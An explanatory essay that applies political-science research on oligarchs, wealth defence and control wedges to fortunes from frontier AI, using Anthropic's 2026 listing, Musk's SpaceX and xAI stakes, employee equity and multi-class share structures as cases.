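# What research on oligarchs implies for fortunes made in frontier AI

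## What researchers mean by an oligarch, and what they have found

An oligarch is a person whose very large fortune gives them political power. Aristotle used the word oligarchy for rule by the wealthy. Modern political scientists, economists and historians have studied how the very rich protect what they own, when they gain control of governments, and when governments gain control of them. Their cases run from Roman senators to the Ukrainian businessmen who took over state industries in the 1990s. Frontier AI firms are companies that train the most capable AI models or supply the chips and data centres those models need. Little of the research deals directly with their founders and investors, so most of what it implies for AI fortunes comes from comparison with other cases.

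### Winters's definition

The comparison depends on who counts as an oligarch, and newspapers use the word loosely. Jeffrey Winters, a political scientist at Northwestern University, gave it a strict meaning in his book *Oligarchy* (2011). Oligarchs, as quoted in a review in La Vie des idées, are "actors who command and control massive concentrations of material resources" that they can use to defend or increase their wealth or social position. Oligarchy in this sense is the politics of wealth defence, meaning everything such people do to keep their fortunes. Such politics can exist in almost any state, which is why Winters calls the United States both a democracy and an oligarchy.

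Elites are a different group from oligarchs, though the two overlap. In FORO's interview *Beyond Elites* (2025), Winters defines elites as people who are far more powerful than an average citizen for reasons other than money, such as elected leaders, union leaders, dictators, the heads of drug cartels and Gandhi. Some of them hold power that others gave them and can take back. An oligarch's power doesn't depend on election and lasts as long as the fortune does. A rich person who wins office is both an oligarch and a member of the elite, and so is an official who uses the office to get rich. By this standard, a salaried chief executive of an AI company who has no large stake in it belongs to the elite but is not an oligarch, even with easy access to ministers.

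Müller (2025), in *Oligarchs are more visible than ever. That also makes them more vulnerable*, summarises Winters as placing the line between oligarchs and the merely affluent at around the top tenth of the top 1 percent, which is higher than most people would put it. People above the line can afford the lawyers and accountants needed to set up shell companies and move money to tax havens. Those below it, whom wealth managers call the "mass affluent", include surgeons and law partners who earn a great deal but cannot afford that help.

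### From castles to tax lawyers

Wealth defence comes in two forms. Property defence protects a fortune against seizure, and income defence protects it against taxation. Winters traces the shift from the first to the second in *Oligarchy and Democracy*, a 2011 essay in The American Interest. For most of history the rich had to defend their property themselves, with castles and militias. Under the modern state they disarmed and submitted to the law, which in return protected their property from the poor, from one another and from the state itself. But a state strong enough to guarantee property is also strong enough to tax it, so the rich in such countries worry mainly about taxation.

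Winters sorts oligarchies into four types by whether the rich use force themselves and whether shared institutions or individuals hold power. In a warring oligarchy, each rich man has his own armed followers, as the lords of medieval Europe did. In a ruling oligarchy, the rich govern together and keep one another in check. The Roman Republic worked this way until commanders like Julius Caesar gained personal control of the legions. In a sultanistic oligarchy, one ruler holds the means of violence and arbitrates among rich people who have none. The Public Source's *What is Oligarchy?* gives Suharto's Indonesia as a leading case. In a civil oligarchy, such as the United States, impersonal laws and courts protect the property of the rich. Winters also puts Singapore in this group, which suggests that the type depends more on courts than on competitive elections. An owner's main worry under a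 ruler like Suharto is losing the company, whereas in a civil oligarchy it is usually taxes.

The American income tax is Winters's main evidence that income defence works. Congress passed a tax in 1894 that exempted all but the richest 0.1 percent. Their lawyers took it to the Supreme Court, which struck it down by five votes to four. A constitutional amendment brought the tax back in 1913, and the top rate rose from 7 percent in 1915 to 77 percent in 1918. Many of the rich then stopped filing. By 1921 their filings had fallen to an average of 19 percent of the 1916 level, and filings by people making over $1 million a year had fallen to 10 percent of it. Filings by the mass affluent rose by 32 percent between 1916 and 1925. Congress cut taxes on top incomes in 1921, 1924 and 1926, which lowered the top rate to 25 percent, and the rich went back to filing.

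The comparison with the affluent makes this argument persuasive. The affluent outnumbered the oligarchs by about a hundred to one and did not lack education or political skill, yet the tax burden shifted onto them. The recession of 1920–21 presumably accounts for some of the missing returns, since it also reduced large incomes, but it does not explain why tax rates then fell as they did.

The tax rates that followed are harder to reconcile with the theory. The top rate rose to 63 percent in 1932 and 94 percent in 1944, and stayed above 90 percent until 1964. Winters explains this by distinguishing ordinary politics, in which oligarchs are strong, from crises such as depressions and wars, in which their usual means of influence stop working and politicians consider measures they would otherwise never touch. That fits the 1930s and 1940s well. It fits the 1950s less well, and a theory that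 lets a crisis explain tax rates nearly twenty years after it ended is hard to disprove. Winters answers that the rich needed decades to build what he calls the income defence industry, made up of the lawyers, accountants, lobbyists and wealth managers who serve only them. By his figures, American oligarchs paid an effective tax rate of about 55 percent in the 1970s. In 2007 the 400 highest earners paid 16.5 percent.

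### Measuring the gap

In *Oligarchy in the United States?* (2009), Winters and fellow political scientist Benjamin Page proposed a measure of how unequal the contestants are. Their material power index divides the average wealth (or income) of a group of rich people by the average wealth (or income) of the bottom 90 percent of the population. The ordinary citizen scores one. For example, if the bottom 90 percent own $100,000 each on average, a person with $1 billion scores 10,000. Most readers encounter the article's best-known figure second-hand, through campaigners such as Patriotic Millionaires in *Spread the Power*. Winters has since given other figures, including one in a May 2026 interview with Democracy Now!

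| Year | Who | Compared with | Multiple | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Richest 400 Americans | Average of the bottom 90 percent | Over 22,000 | Patriotic Millionaires |
| 2011 | Richest Americans, by income | Average of the bottom 90 percent | Just over 10,000 | The American Interest |
| 2011 | Richest Americans, by wealth | Average of the bottom 90 percent | 30,000 | The American Interest |
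| 2011 | Richest Americans, by wealth without home equity | Average of the bottom 90 percent | 50,000 | The American Interest |
| 2026 | Average member of the Forbes 400, by wealth | Median American | 140,000 | Democracy Now! |

The 2026 figure has a different denominator, so the table can't be read as a time series. Wealth is so skewed that the median American owns less than the average across the bottom 90 percent, so the change raises the multiple even if no fortune has grown. Winters's estimate for Roman senators also changed, from roughly 10,000 times their society's average in his 2011 figures to 16,000 times in 2026. The gap between oligarchs and the affluent is steadier. In the 2011 figures, people just above the 90th percentile of income score between four and seven, while the weakest oligarchs score between 125 and 200.

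Patriotic Millionaires presents the 22,000 as a ratio of political power, but the index is based on money, and Winters warns in The American Interest that there is "no precise algorithm for translating financial power into political power". Someone with $1 billion to spend on politics may or may not have a thousand times the influence of someone with $1 million. The index shows what the rich could bring to a fight over policy. It doesn't measure whether they win, and the evidence on that is mixed. Martin Gilens and Page found in 2014 that American policy overwhelmingly follows the preferences of the rich. Alexander Branham and co-authors later pointed out that the middle class usually wants the same things, and that where the two disagreed, the rich got their way 53 percent of the time. *The Oligarchy Myth* (Dresdale, 2026) emphasizes that number. But the number covers policy in general,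 while Winters claims a near-veto for oligarchs only over threats to concentrated wealth. He expects them to be as divided as everybody else on abortion or immigration.

### Are technology founders oligarchs?

Dresdale thinks the word "oligarch" does not fit most American billionaires, because of where their money came from. He relies on *The Economist*'s crony-capitalism index, which separates billionaire wealth made in sectors that depend heavily on the state (mining, telecoms, casinos, defence) from wealth made in competitive ones. In 2023 crony wealth came to 19 percent of GDP in Russia and 2 percent in the United States. He thinks a founder who builds a product that hundreds of millions of people choose to use has done them a service, and that scorn should go to those who got rich through closeness to power. He adds that billionaires keep losing in politics. Tom Steyer, an investor,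 spent over $200 million of his own money on the 2026 race for governor of California and was eliminated in the primary. Cowen argues in *America Isn't an Oligarchy* that most public money goes to schools, roads, pensions and health care, which voters want and billionaires mostly have no stake in.

These are good arguments against the claim that billionaires run America. They are weaker against Winters's theory, which is about who avoids paying for the schools and roads. Dresdale's better example against that theory is that New York and California, home to 38 percent of the country's billionaires, both have among the highest top rates of state income tax. If oligarchs hold a near-veto over threats to their wealth, it is odd that they don't use it where they live. Winters could reply that published rates are a poor measure of what the very rich pay. The federal figures would support him, but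 somebody would need to show it state by state.

An essay in UnHerd takes the opposite view. Russia supposedly has oligarchs while America has only rich people, some of them hundreds of times richer, and the essay disputes that the American fortunes were made cleanly. Elon Musk's companies have earned tens of billions of dollars from government contracts, and Tesla and SpaceX needed public loans, contracts and favourable policies to survive their early years. The essay also cites the economist Mariana Mazzucato, who showed that most of the technology that makes an iPhone smart, from GPS to the touchscreen, came out of publicly funded research. This is weaker evidence than the contracts, because anyone was free to build on that research and a few people got rich from it. The contracts are a problem for an index that sorts fortunes by sector, since a rocket company or an AI company can sell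 to both consumers and armies.

The essay's deeper objection is that oligarchs should be defined by the great power they exercise, not by how they got their money. The legal scholar Julie Cohen also applies the word to technology founders. Washington Monthly proposes a stricter definition, under which founders and billionaires are oligarchs only if their wealth and power each help produce and protect the other. Charles Pinckney, a South Carolina planter, meets this definition because he used his seat at the Constitutional Convention to win a clause on fugitive slaves that protected his own property. Benjamin Franklin was also rich and influential, but he doesn't meet it because he did not use public authority to guard his fortune.

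Defenders of the founders also say that they do not want to rule. This is mostly true, and Müller notes that it is unusual for oligarchs to take office themselves. Billionaires are 4,000 times likelier than ordinary people to hold office, according to an Oxfam report covered by Fortune (2026), but so few ordinary people hold office that most billionaires could still never run for anything. Whether the founders want to rule also does not settle whether they are oligarchs in Winters's sense. He told FORO that some oligarchs are quite passive and let others spend the time and money, and that most have understood that high visibility is risky.

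Winters is certain that America has oligarchs. When a student told him that the country merely has rich people, he answered that this could be true only if wealth had somehow lost its political power. He treats the technology billionaires as the most visible part of a much larger group, whose most famous members were different twenty years ago and will be different again in twenty years. He was more tentative about AI in the Democracy Now! interview. He said that very few people control the technology, that they mean to profit from it, and that if it also puts many people out of work, the result could be extreme inequality and possibly instability.

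Winters's definition of an oligarch is the most useful of the competing ones for AI fortunes, because it does not require anyone to decide in advance whether a founder deserved the money or has captured the state. Anyone with a large enough fortune qualifies, and how they use it is a separate question to investigate. The drawback is that Winters also attributes a motive to oligarchs, which is defending their wealth. La Vie des idées objects that he assumes this motive drove his historical rulers without proving it, when many of them may have wanted riches in order to hold power. It also asks when a country would not be an oligarchy on his terms, and prefers to speak of "oligarchic elements" in places where the rich mainly control their own tax rates. Both objections seem fair. An AI founder who cares more about steering the technology than about the money would fit the theory badly.

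### How far the evidence stretches

The cases in Winters's book are widely varied, and include Athens, Rome, medieval Venice and Siena, Indonesia, the Philippines, Singapore, the United States, mafia commissions, feuding Appalachian families and chiefs from 2300 BCE. But each of the four types rests on a handful of examples that Winters picked, and the strongest chapter, on Indonesia, draws on interviews with members of that country's oligarchy alone.

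Much of the other research concerns natural resources and heavy industry that once belonged to a state, and Ukraine is a typical case. *Ukrainian-style oligarchic economies* (Karnowski and Szufel, 2025) lists the industries in which oligarchs owned more than half, with coke, iron ore, coal, metal tubing, oil refining and electricity distribution at the top. Most of the fortunes date from the botched privatisations of the 1990s. A 2021 Ukrainian law defines an oligarch as someone who meets three of four tests: taking part in public life, having significant influence over the media, controlling a local monopoly, and holding more than $83 million. Its drafters had owners of steelworks and television channels in mind. Findings about mine owners may not carry over to AI, because a mine can't move and its value depends on a licence and a world price, while an AI company's value depends a good deal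 on staff who can resign and on what investors expect of models that do not exist yet.

There is little direct research on technology fortunes so far. Naudé (2025), in *Good-for-Nothing Entrepreneurs*, argues that technology billionaires erode democracy, and shows that in the ten countries with the most billionaires, their number rose as democracy scores fell. This doesn't show that billionaires caused the decline, because any two trends that move steadily in opposite directions will correlate. Scores stayed stable in Germany, with 132 billionaires, and Canada, with 67, which Naudé attributes to their fortunes being older and coming from industry and retail. But Russia and Hong Kong had declines among the steepest on his list, and software founders had little to do with either.

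Researchers also mostly see the rich people who became famous, such as those who bought newspapers, ran for office or went to prison. Müller reports the sociologist Brooke Harrington's observation that some rich people pay professionals to keep them off the Forbes list. It is hard to say which way this biases the findings, because the less visible people may have had no influence worth hiding, or may have been the best at wealth defence.

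Even so, the older cases suggest four questions to ask about any fortune. The first is who controls it, since Winters defines oligarchs by command over resources, and a person can command far more than they own. The second is whether it can be moved. The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that the rich put up with democracy more easily once their assets are mobile and harder to redistribute. The third is what it buys. In the American record, wealth has bought lower taxes more reliably than election victories. The fourth is who can take it away. Suharto could take a tycoon's fortune himself. Hardly anyone used to be able to take an American founder's, though even Dresdale, who rejects the whole charge of oligarchy, worries about a president who intervenes personally in merger reviews and broadcast licences.

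## How frontier AI creates fortunes, and who holds them

Most of an AI fortune consists of shares in a company whose expected profits lie years ahead. The shares bring their owner little cash, and their value can change by billions of dollars in a day. It is easiest to see how such a fortune arises at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, because the company had to publish its accounts and its founders' holdings when it listed on the stock market in November 2026.

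### From investment to net worth

Seven people who had left OpenAI founded Anthropic in January 2021. A start-up's founders own nearly all of its shares at first, when the shares are worth little. The company then creates new shares and sells them to investors. Each sale reduces the founders' percentage but also sets a price for the shares they already hold. In Anthropic's last private round, in May and June 2026, investors paid $45.7 billion for less than 5 percent of the company, or $58.90 a share after adjustment for a later split. The money went to Anthropic, but each founder held about 240 million shares. Lichtenberg (2026) calculates in *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* that each founder's stake was then worth around $14 billion.

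Investors' money pays for computing power and staff until customers' payments can. *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that the company's revenue was $33.2 billion in the nine months to September 2026, up from $2.5 billion a year earlier. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a blogger's close reading of the company's filing, reports that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion, and that more cash came in than went out in the first half of the year. But the accounts show a net loss of $104 billion for the nine months. Most of the loss comes from notes that lenders could exchange for shares. When the shares rose in value, so did the notes, and Anthropic had to book the increase as a loss.

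A share price reflects the profits investors expect in the future, discounted because money later is worth less than money now. If profit grows at a steady rate forever, a company's value equals next year's profit divided by the gap between the return investors demand and the growth rate. Suppose investors demand 10 percent and expect growth of 5 percent. To be worth $1.5 trillion, a company would then have to make $75 billion in profit next year. If investors cut their growth forecast to 4 percent, its value drops to $1.25 trillion, even though the present business hasn't changed. Anthropic's growth is far from steady, but the further away a company's profits are, the more its share price depends on forecasts.

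Anthropic's stock had a rough first two weeks of trading. It rose on its first day (Cameron, *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*, 2026), then fell below the listing price (AiSeek, *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing*, 2026), before reaching a record on 3 December (每日经济新闻, *Anthropic股价上涨6.3% 创上市以来新高*, 2026).

| 2026 | Price per share | Value of 240 million shares | Price reported by |
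|---|---|---|---|
| Private round, May–June | $58.90 | $14.1 billion | Lichtenberg |
| Listing price, 18 November | $83.00 | $19.9 billion | Oreskovic |
| First day's close, 19 November | $97.17 | $23.3 billion | Cameron |
| Low, late November | $73.85 | $17.7 billion | AiSeek |
| During trading, 3 December | $118.86 | $28.5 billion | 每日经济新闻 |

Published valuations of the whole company are harder to compare because they imply different numbers of shares. The press valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion at $83 a share, which implies about 18 billion shares, and at $1.57 trillion at $118.86 a share, which implies about 13 billion. The larger count presumably includes shares that employees have a right to acquire but do not own yet.

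Much of the money raised ends up with other companies. *Anthropic to debut on Wall Street with a $1.5 trillion valuation* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that by the time of the listing, Anthropic had signed leases and other deals that commit it to spend $900 billion on computing power and infrastructure, including $70 billion within twelve months. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) counts $417 billion of future leases in the October filing. Some of the suppliers are also investors. Google and Nvidia were among seven partners that agreed to buy $26 billion of non-voting stock at the listing price. Money invested in Anthropic can therefore become revenue for Google or Nvidia and increase their founders' fortunes. Because of these ties, AI fortunes are also likely to fall together.

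### Wealth on paper

Elon Musk's fortune has changed even more than the Anthropic founders'. SpaceX, his rocket and satellite company, which now includes the AI company xAI, listed in June 2026 at $135 a share. The listing raised his estimated wealth, although the company's rockets and data centres were the same as the week before. He was worth about $813 billion beforehand, according to CBS News' *Elon Musk becomes the world's first trillionaire with SpaceX's IPO*, and an estimated $1.1 trillion afterwards, on a company valuation of $1.77 trillion, according to Betz and Revell (2026) in *SpaceX makes historic debut; Musk solidifies status as world’s first trillionaire*.

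Less than two weeks later, a fall in technology shares had taken Musk back below $1 trillion (Compton 2026, *Elon Musk loses trillionaire status after tech sell-off erases billions from fortune*). He was above it again in early October (Burleigh 2026, *Elon Musk is a trillionaire again*) and below it again by 3 December, when Bloomberg's index put his fortune at just over $900 billion (NEWSru.co.il 2026, *BBI*). That is still more than the combined $859 billion of the next three people on the list, Jeff Bezos, Larry Page and Sergey Brin.

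Nobody could turn a fortune like this into cash at the quoted price. That price reflects trades in a small fraction of the shares, and a founder selling a large block would lower it and alarm other investors. Anthropic offered 980 million shares at its listing, but existing holders supplied only 23.6 million of them, worth just under $2 billion. The filing named all seven founders as possible sellers, but even if they supplied all 23.6 million, they sold less than 2 percent of their holdings.

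Owners who want cash without selling their shares can pledge them to a bank as security for a loan worth a fraction of their value. They owe no capital gains tax because they have sold nothing. If the shares gain more than the loan costs in interest, the owner profits. If the price falls far enough, the bank demands more security or sells the shares, which pushes the price down further. Company boards sometimes limit the practice for this reason. Tesla, Musk's car company, caps his loans at 25 percent of the value of the shares he pledges, and at $3.5 billion in total. Under the same 25 percent limit, an Anthropic founder who pledged $4 billion of stock, about a seventh of the founder's stake, could borrow $1 billion. That is five times what Tom Steyer spent on his run for governor of California. Owners can't spend all their paper wealth, but the part they can turn into cash is still very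 large by the standards of politics.

### Who holds the shares

SpaceX and Anthropic had similar valuations when they listed, yet Musk is more than thirty times richer than any Anthropic founder, mostly because he owns a much larger share of his company. His SpaceX stake was worth about $866 billion at the listing, according to The Business Times' *SpaceX IPO makes Elon Musk the world's first trillionaire* (2026), or 49 percent of the company's value. Lichtenberg estimates that an Anthropic founder owns about 1.4 percent. Each founder's stake is small because the seven founders split their shares almost equally and the company sold a great deal of stock in five years to pay for computing power. The founders also control a special share with 50.1 percent of the vote on most matters, but it carries no economic rights, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), so it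 adds nothing to their wealth.

Only part of Musk's fortune comes from AI. When SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026, the deal valued xAI at $250 billion and SpaceX at $1 trillion, which made xAI a fifth of the combined company. If that proportion still held in June, Musk's share of xAI was worth around $170 billion. This is a rough guess, because the value investors place on the rocket business may also partly reflect AI.

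Anthropic's employees own more of the company than its founders do. They held about 1.8 billion options to buy shares, at an average price of $2.91, and over 1.1 billion other share awards. Cameron values these holdings at close to $250 billion at the listing price, compared with about $140 billion for the seven founders. The company had around 5,300 employees in September. Hill.com estimates suggest that the listing made nearly all of them millionaires, with up to 2,800 holding more than $10 million and 600 early employees holding more than $100 million. These estimates come from a model, not from anyone's financial records. Employees can now begin to sell the stock they have earned outright.

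Outside investors also did well. Sound Ventures, actor Ashton Kutcher's venture capital firm, invested $435 million and now has a stake worth about $7 billion. A fund's clients usually receive most of such a gain and its partners take a share, so venture capital produces fewer enormous personal fortunes than its returns suggest.

State funds from the Gulf also hold stakes. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, has invested in OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic, and the Qatar Investment Authority has invested in xAI and Anthropic. No private person owns these stakes. But Winters's definition of an oligarch depends on command over wealth, and Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, a brother of the Emirati president, has that command as chair of MGX.

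OpenAI is still private and does not plan to list until 2027. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026) reports that OpenAI has lowered its valuation target, the value it hopes investors will accept, to $1.25 trillion. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate committee in 2023 that he had no equity in the company, and its restructuring in October 2025 gave him none. His fortune, which Forbes has put at around $2 billion, came from other investments. Unless his holdings have changed, Altman qualifies as an oligarch only modestly, and most of his power comes from his job as chief executive, from which the board briefly removed him in 2023.

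The other large holders made their fortunes before the current AI boom, in search, advertising, retail, databases and graphics chips. Mother Jones (2026) charts Page, Brin, Bezos, Mark Zuckerberg, Larry Ellison and Jensen Huang alongside Musk as the "AI barons" whose wealth has risen sharply since 2020. Their stakes vary widely. Ellison owns roughly 40 percent of Oracle, Zuckerberg about 13 percent of Meta, and Huang between 3 and 4 percent of Nvidia. Nobody can say exactly how much of Page's wealth comes from Google's AI models and how much from its search advertising. A founder who loses his post as chief executive keeps his shares, which is the practical difference between elites and oligarchs.

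### How large these fortunes are

Scoring these fortunes on the material power index requires a current figure for the average wealth of the bottom 90 percent. The Federal Reserve estimates that this group held roughly $54 trillion in 2025. Divided among about 120 million households, that is about $450,000 each.

| Holder | Wealth | Divided by $450,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Musk, 3 December 2026 | $900 billion | 2,000,000 |
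| Anthropic founder, 3 December 2026 | $28.5 billion | 63,000 |
| Early Anthropic employee | $100 million | 220 |
| Anthropic employee | $10 million | 22 |

A single Anthropic founder now scores almost three times as high on the index as the 400 richest Americans did on average in 2009. Musk scores about thirty times as high as that founder. The employees with $100 million score slightly higher than Winters's weakest oligarchs did in 2011, so one listing may have created several hundred new oligarchs, though Winters's figures used income. The employees with $10 million are only mass affluent. The index counts shares at their market price, so it has all the weaknesses of paper wealth. But even if Musk could use only a tenth of his fortune, he would still score 200,000.

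Musk's fortune equals about 2.8 percent of an American GDP of roughly $32 trillion, which is unusual but not unprecedented. John D. Rockefeller, the founder of Standard Oil, had around $900 million in 1913 by the usual estimate, or 2.3 percent of GDP. In early 2004, Forbes put the fortune of Mikhail Khodorkovsky, a Russian oil magnate then in prison, at $15 billion, about 3 percent of Russia's GDP. Bill Gates was the richest American in 1992 with $6.3 billion, or 0.1 percent of GDP. Each of Anthropic's seven founders now has a fortune nearly as large relative to GDP as Gates had then.

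Rockefeller and Khodorkovsky owned large parts of companies that already made big profits from oil. Investors value Anthropic at about 35 times its annualized revenue for the first nine months of 2026, and it has barely begun to make an operating profit.

### Will the profits last?

Gerry Tsoukalas, a professor at Oxford's business school, told Newsweek that Anthropic must now grow into "a valuation that assumes it wins at absolutely everything". Economists and lawyers disagree about whether any AI company can stay ahead long enough to do that.

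The case for lasting profits rests on economies of scale. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, point out that training a model costs a great deal but answering one more question costs little, so the company with the most customers can spread the cost of training most thinly. One model can also edit text, check code and plan holidays, so the same investment can earn money in many industries. By the time the paper appeared, spending on computing power for frontier models had tripled every year for fifteen years, and few companies can keep raising that much money. Skilled researchers also prefer to work at the companies that have the computing power.

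But Korinek and Vipra also found fierce competition. When they wrote their first draft in September 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 had a clear lead. A little over a year later, 16 labs had models that beat the original GPT-4, and xAI had reached the top three within 17 months of its founding. Users preferred the best model to the second best only about 55 percent of the time. Many observers thought prices barely covered the cost of running the models. Economists call this Bertrand competition, in which companies with near-identical products undercut one another until the price equals the cost of serving one more customer, which leaves nothing to pay for training.

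Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, argue that this will continue because anyone can match today's best model about six months later for far less money. They cite an estimate that the cost of training a model to a given level of ability halves every eight months, so a model that costs $1 billion to train today would cost $125 million in two years. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported spending just over $5 million, not counting the research that made it possible, to train a model better than GPT-4, which had cost OpenAI over $100 million. Many of these followers publish their models as open weights, which anyone can download and run. Prices at the frontier also fell. In January 2025, OpenAI's best public model cost $10 per million input tokens (the word fragments that models read), and by August its more capable successor cost $1.25.

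Goldstein and Salib also doubt that collecting the most user data will keep making the most popular AI product better, as it did in social media. AI companies now improve their models largely through reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on tasks that engineers design. This depends less on having a huge user base. Another legal scholar, Barnett (2026), finds that even the largest technology platforms face significant competition in AI.

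Goldstein and Salib are right about the competition, but events since then count against the idea that it makes frontier models cheap commodities. Anthropic's revenue grew thirteenfold in a year when customers could download free models only some months behind, so many businesses will evidently pay a lot for a lead of a few months. Goldstein and Salib also estimate the fixed cost of training at about $1 billion, in a market worth over $10 billion. Anthropic's $900 billion of commitments make that estimate look dated. Much of the money will go to serving customers rather than training, so not all of it is a barrier to rivals. Still, a company that earns its profit from a lead of a few months has to keep spending to maintain that lead, and investors price its shares as if it can do so for decades.

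Profits may last longer among the suppliers. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that Nvidia had 98 percent of the market for data-centre graphics chips in early 2024, while the companies that bought them were competing for customers. Google's own AI chips have since become serious competition for Nvidia's. If the suppliers keep most of the profit, Huang, Page and Brin will make more from AI than the founders of companies that only make models.

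Goldstein and Salib describe a future in which AI companies have huge revenues and tiny margins, reduce wealth inequality, and are still immensely powerful. The companies' founders would then have much smaller fortunes but a great deal of influence, which a theory of wealth defence would not explain well. Founders could also do well financially even if the profits never arrive, provided they sell their shares while investors still expect those profits. Anthropic's founders have so far kept nearly all their wealth in the company.

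## How founders keep control after selling shares

Companies normally attach one vote to each share. Shareholders elect a board of directors, and the board appoints and dismisses the chief executive, so a founder who sells most of the shares can also lose the job of running the company. Many technology founders have avoided this with multi-class shares, some of which carry more votes than others. The control wedge measures this extra voting power as an owner's share of the votes divided by their share of the company's economic value. Someone with 10 percent of both has a wedge of one, and someone with 50 percent of the votes and 10 percent of the value has a wedge of five.

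### Family groups and political influence

Most research on control wedges concerns old business families. In *Corporate Ownership Around the World* (1999), the economists Rafael La Porta, Florencio Lopez-de-Silanes and Andrei Shleifer traced who ultimately controlled the 20 largest listed companies in each of 27 rich economies, counting anyone with at least 20 percent of the votes as a controlling owner. Only about 36 percent of the companies had no such owner, while families controlled 30 percent and governments 18 percent. Controlling owners typically had much more power than their investment justified.

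Their main way of keeping control was the pyramid. Suppose a family owns 51 percent of one company, which owns 51 percent of a second, which owns 51 percent of a third. The family wins every vote at all three companies, but its economic stake in the third is only 13 percent (0.51 × 0.51 × 0.51). If the third company loses $100 million, the family loses $13 million and outside investors lose the rest.

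In their 2005 review, *Corporate Governance, Economic Entrenchment, and Growth*, Randall Morck, Daniel Wolfenzon and Bernard Yeung suggested that political influence depends more on what a person controls than on what they own. Whoever controls a company decides where it builds, whom it hires and what it lobbies for. A family that controls much of an economy with little capital therefore has far more influence than its wealth alone would bring. It can use that influence to preserve rules that suit it, such as weak protection for outside investors, which makes it harder for new rivals to raise money. Morck and his colleagues called this economic entrenchment and argued that it slows innovation and growth.

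The evidence on growth is mostly about inheritance. In 2000, Morck, Yeung and David Stangeland found that countries where billionaire heirs held a lot of wealth relative to GDP grew more slowly than others at a similar level of development, while countries with more self-made billionaire wealth grew faster. AI founders are self-made, so this finding favours them, at least until their children inherit the shares. The argument about political influence applies to them more directly, because it makes no difference to a minister whether the person in control founded the company or inherited it.

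### Ten votes a share

At Meta, the public's shares carry one vote each and Zuckerberg's Class B shares carry ten. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Jensen Huang built Nvidia into a $4 trillion AI giant*, reports that Zuckerberg owns 13.4 percent of the company and controls about 60 percent of the votes, so his share of the votes is about 4.5 times his share of the company. If a founder holds a fraction *s* of a company in ten-vote shares and everyone else has one-vote shares, the founder's share of the votes is 10*s* ÷ (1 + 9*s*). A 13.4 percent stake therefore gives 61 percent of the votes. Under this structure, a founder needs just over one-eleventh of the company, or about 9.1 percent, to hold a majority of the votes.

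This minimum is a problem for a founder who wants to give the money away. In 2015 Zuckerberg pledged to give away 99 percent of his Facebook shares during his lifetime. Class B shares generally convert to one-vote shares when they change hands, so at his present stake he would lose his majority after giving away about a third of them. In 2016 Facebook, as Meta was then called, proposed a new class of non-voting shares that he could give away without losing control. Shareholders sued, and the company dropped the plan in 2017, days before he was due to testify. In October 2026 Meta announced that it would add a non-voting class in 2027.

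Alphabet, Google's parent company, already has a class of non-voting shares. Page and Brin hold just over half of the votes with roughly 12 percent of the stock, so their share of the votes is about four times their share of the stock. Neither has run the company since 2019, but they can still replace its chief executive.

Musk has a smaller wedge at SpaceX because he owns so much of it. Before SpaceX bought xAI and listed, he held about 42 percent of the equity and 79 percent of the votes, a wedge of 1.9. At the listing his stake was about 49 percent, which limits his wedge to about two because he can't hold more than 100 percent of the votes. He would probably win most shareholder votes even with ordinary shares.

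Tesla has ordinary shares, and Musk has had to ask its shareholders for more of them. In 2024 he said he was uncomfortable making Tesla a leader in AI without about 25 percent of the votes. In November 2025 shareholders approved a pay award that could give him up to 12 percent more of the company if Tesla meets a series of targets.

The leading American firms have settled the question of control in very different ways:

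| Company | Who has control | Votes | Economic stake | Who can remove the chief executive | When control ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX | Musk | A majority | About 49% | The board, which Musk's votes elect | If he loses his majority |
| Meta | Zuckerberg | About 60% | 13.4% | The board, which Zuckerberg's votes elect | No set date |
| Alphabet | Page and Brin | Just over 50% | Roughly 12% | The board, which their votes elect | No set date |
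| Anthropic | Seven founders, alongside a trust | 50.1% on general matters | Roughly 10% | The board, most of which the trust elects | When too few founders remain |
| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation | Appoints the whole board | About 26% in October 2025 | The board | No set date |
| Nvidia | No single owner | Huang: 3.58% | Huang: 3.58% | The board | Does not apply |

### Anthropic's five classes of stock

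Anthropic's founders get their extra votes from a separate share that they hold jointly. Their own shares carry one vote each, like the public's, and unlike Zuckerberg, they do not need to keep a minimum stake. The company's October filing and *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describe five classes of shares.

| Class | Holders | Votes | Economic rights |
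|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | One per share, and at most 49.9% in total | Full |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters only | None |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders (one share) | 50.1% on general matters | None |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Same as Class A |
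| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects most of the directors | None |

The Class F share determines the outcome of almost every shareholder vote, including the election of the directors the trust does not choose. Anthropic cannot dilute that share by issuing more stock. The company tells buyers of Class A shares that they generally won't be able to affect the outcome of any vote.

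If most of the founders can't agree on how to vote the share, its votes split in the same proportions as the Class A votes, so public shareholders decide the outcome. The share also disappears once fewer than three of the seven founders have remained in their joint company for 90 days.

The gap between the founders' share of the votes and their share of the equity depends on how many shares the company has. Press valuations imply either 13 billion or 18 billion. Lichtenberg reports that the 846.8 million Class N shares in the company's Public Benefit Fund make up about 5 percent of the company, which implies about 17 billion. The seven founders together hold about 1.68 billion shares, and each has pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity.

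| Total shares | Founders' stake now | Wedge now | Stake after giving away 80% | Wedge after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 billion | 12.9% | 3.9 | 2.6% | 19 |
| 17 billion | 9.9% | 5.1 | 2.0% | 25 |
| 18 billion | 9.3% | 5.4 | 1.9% | 27 |

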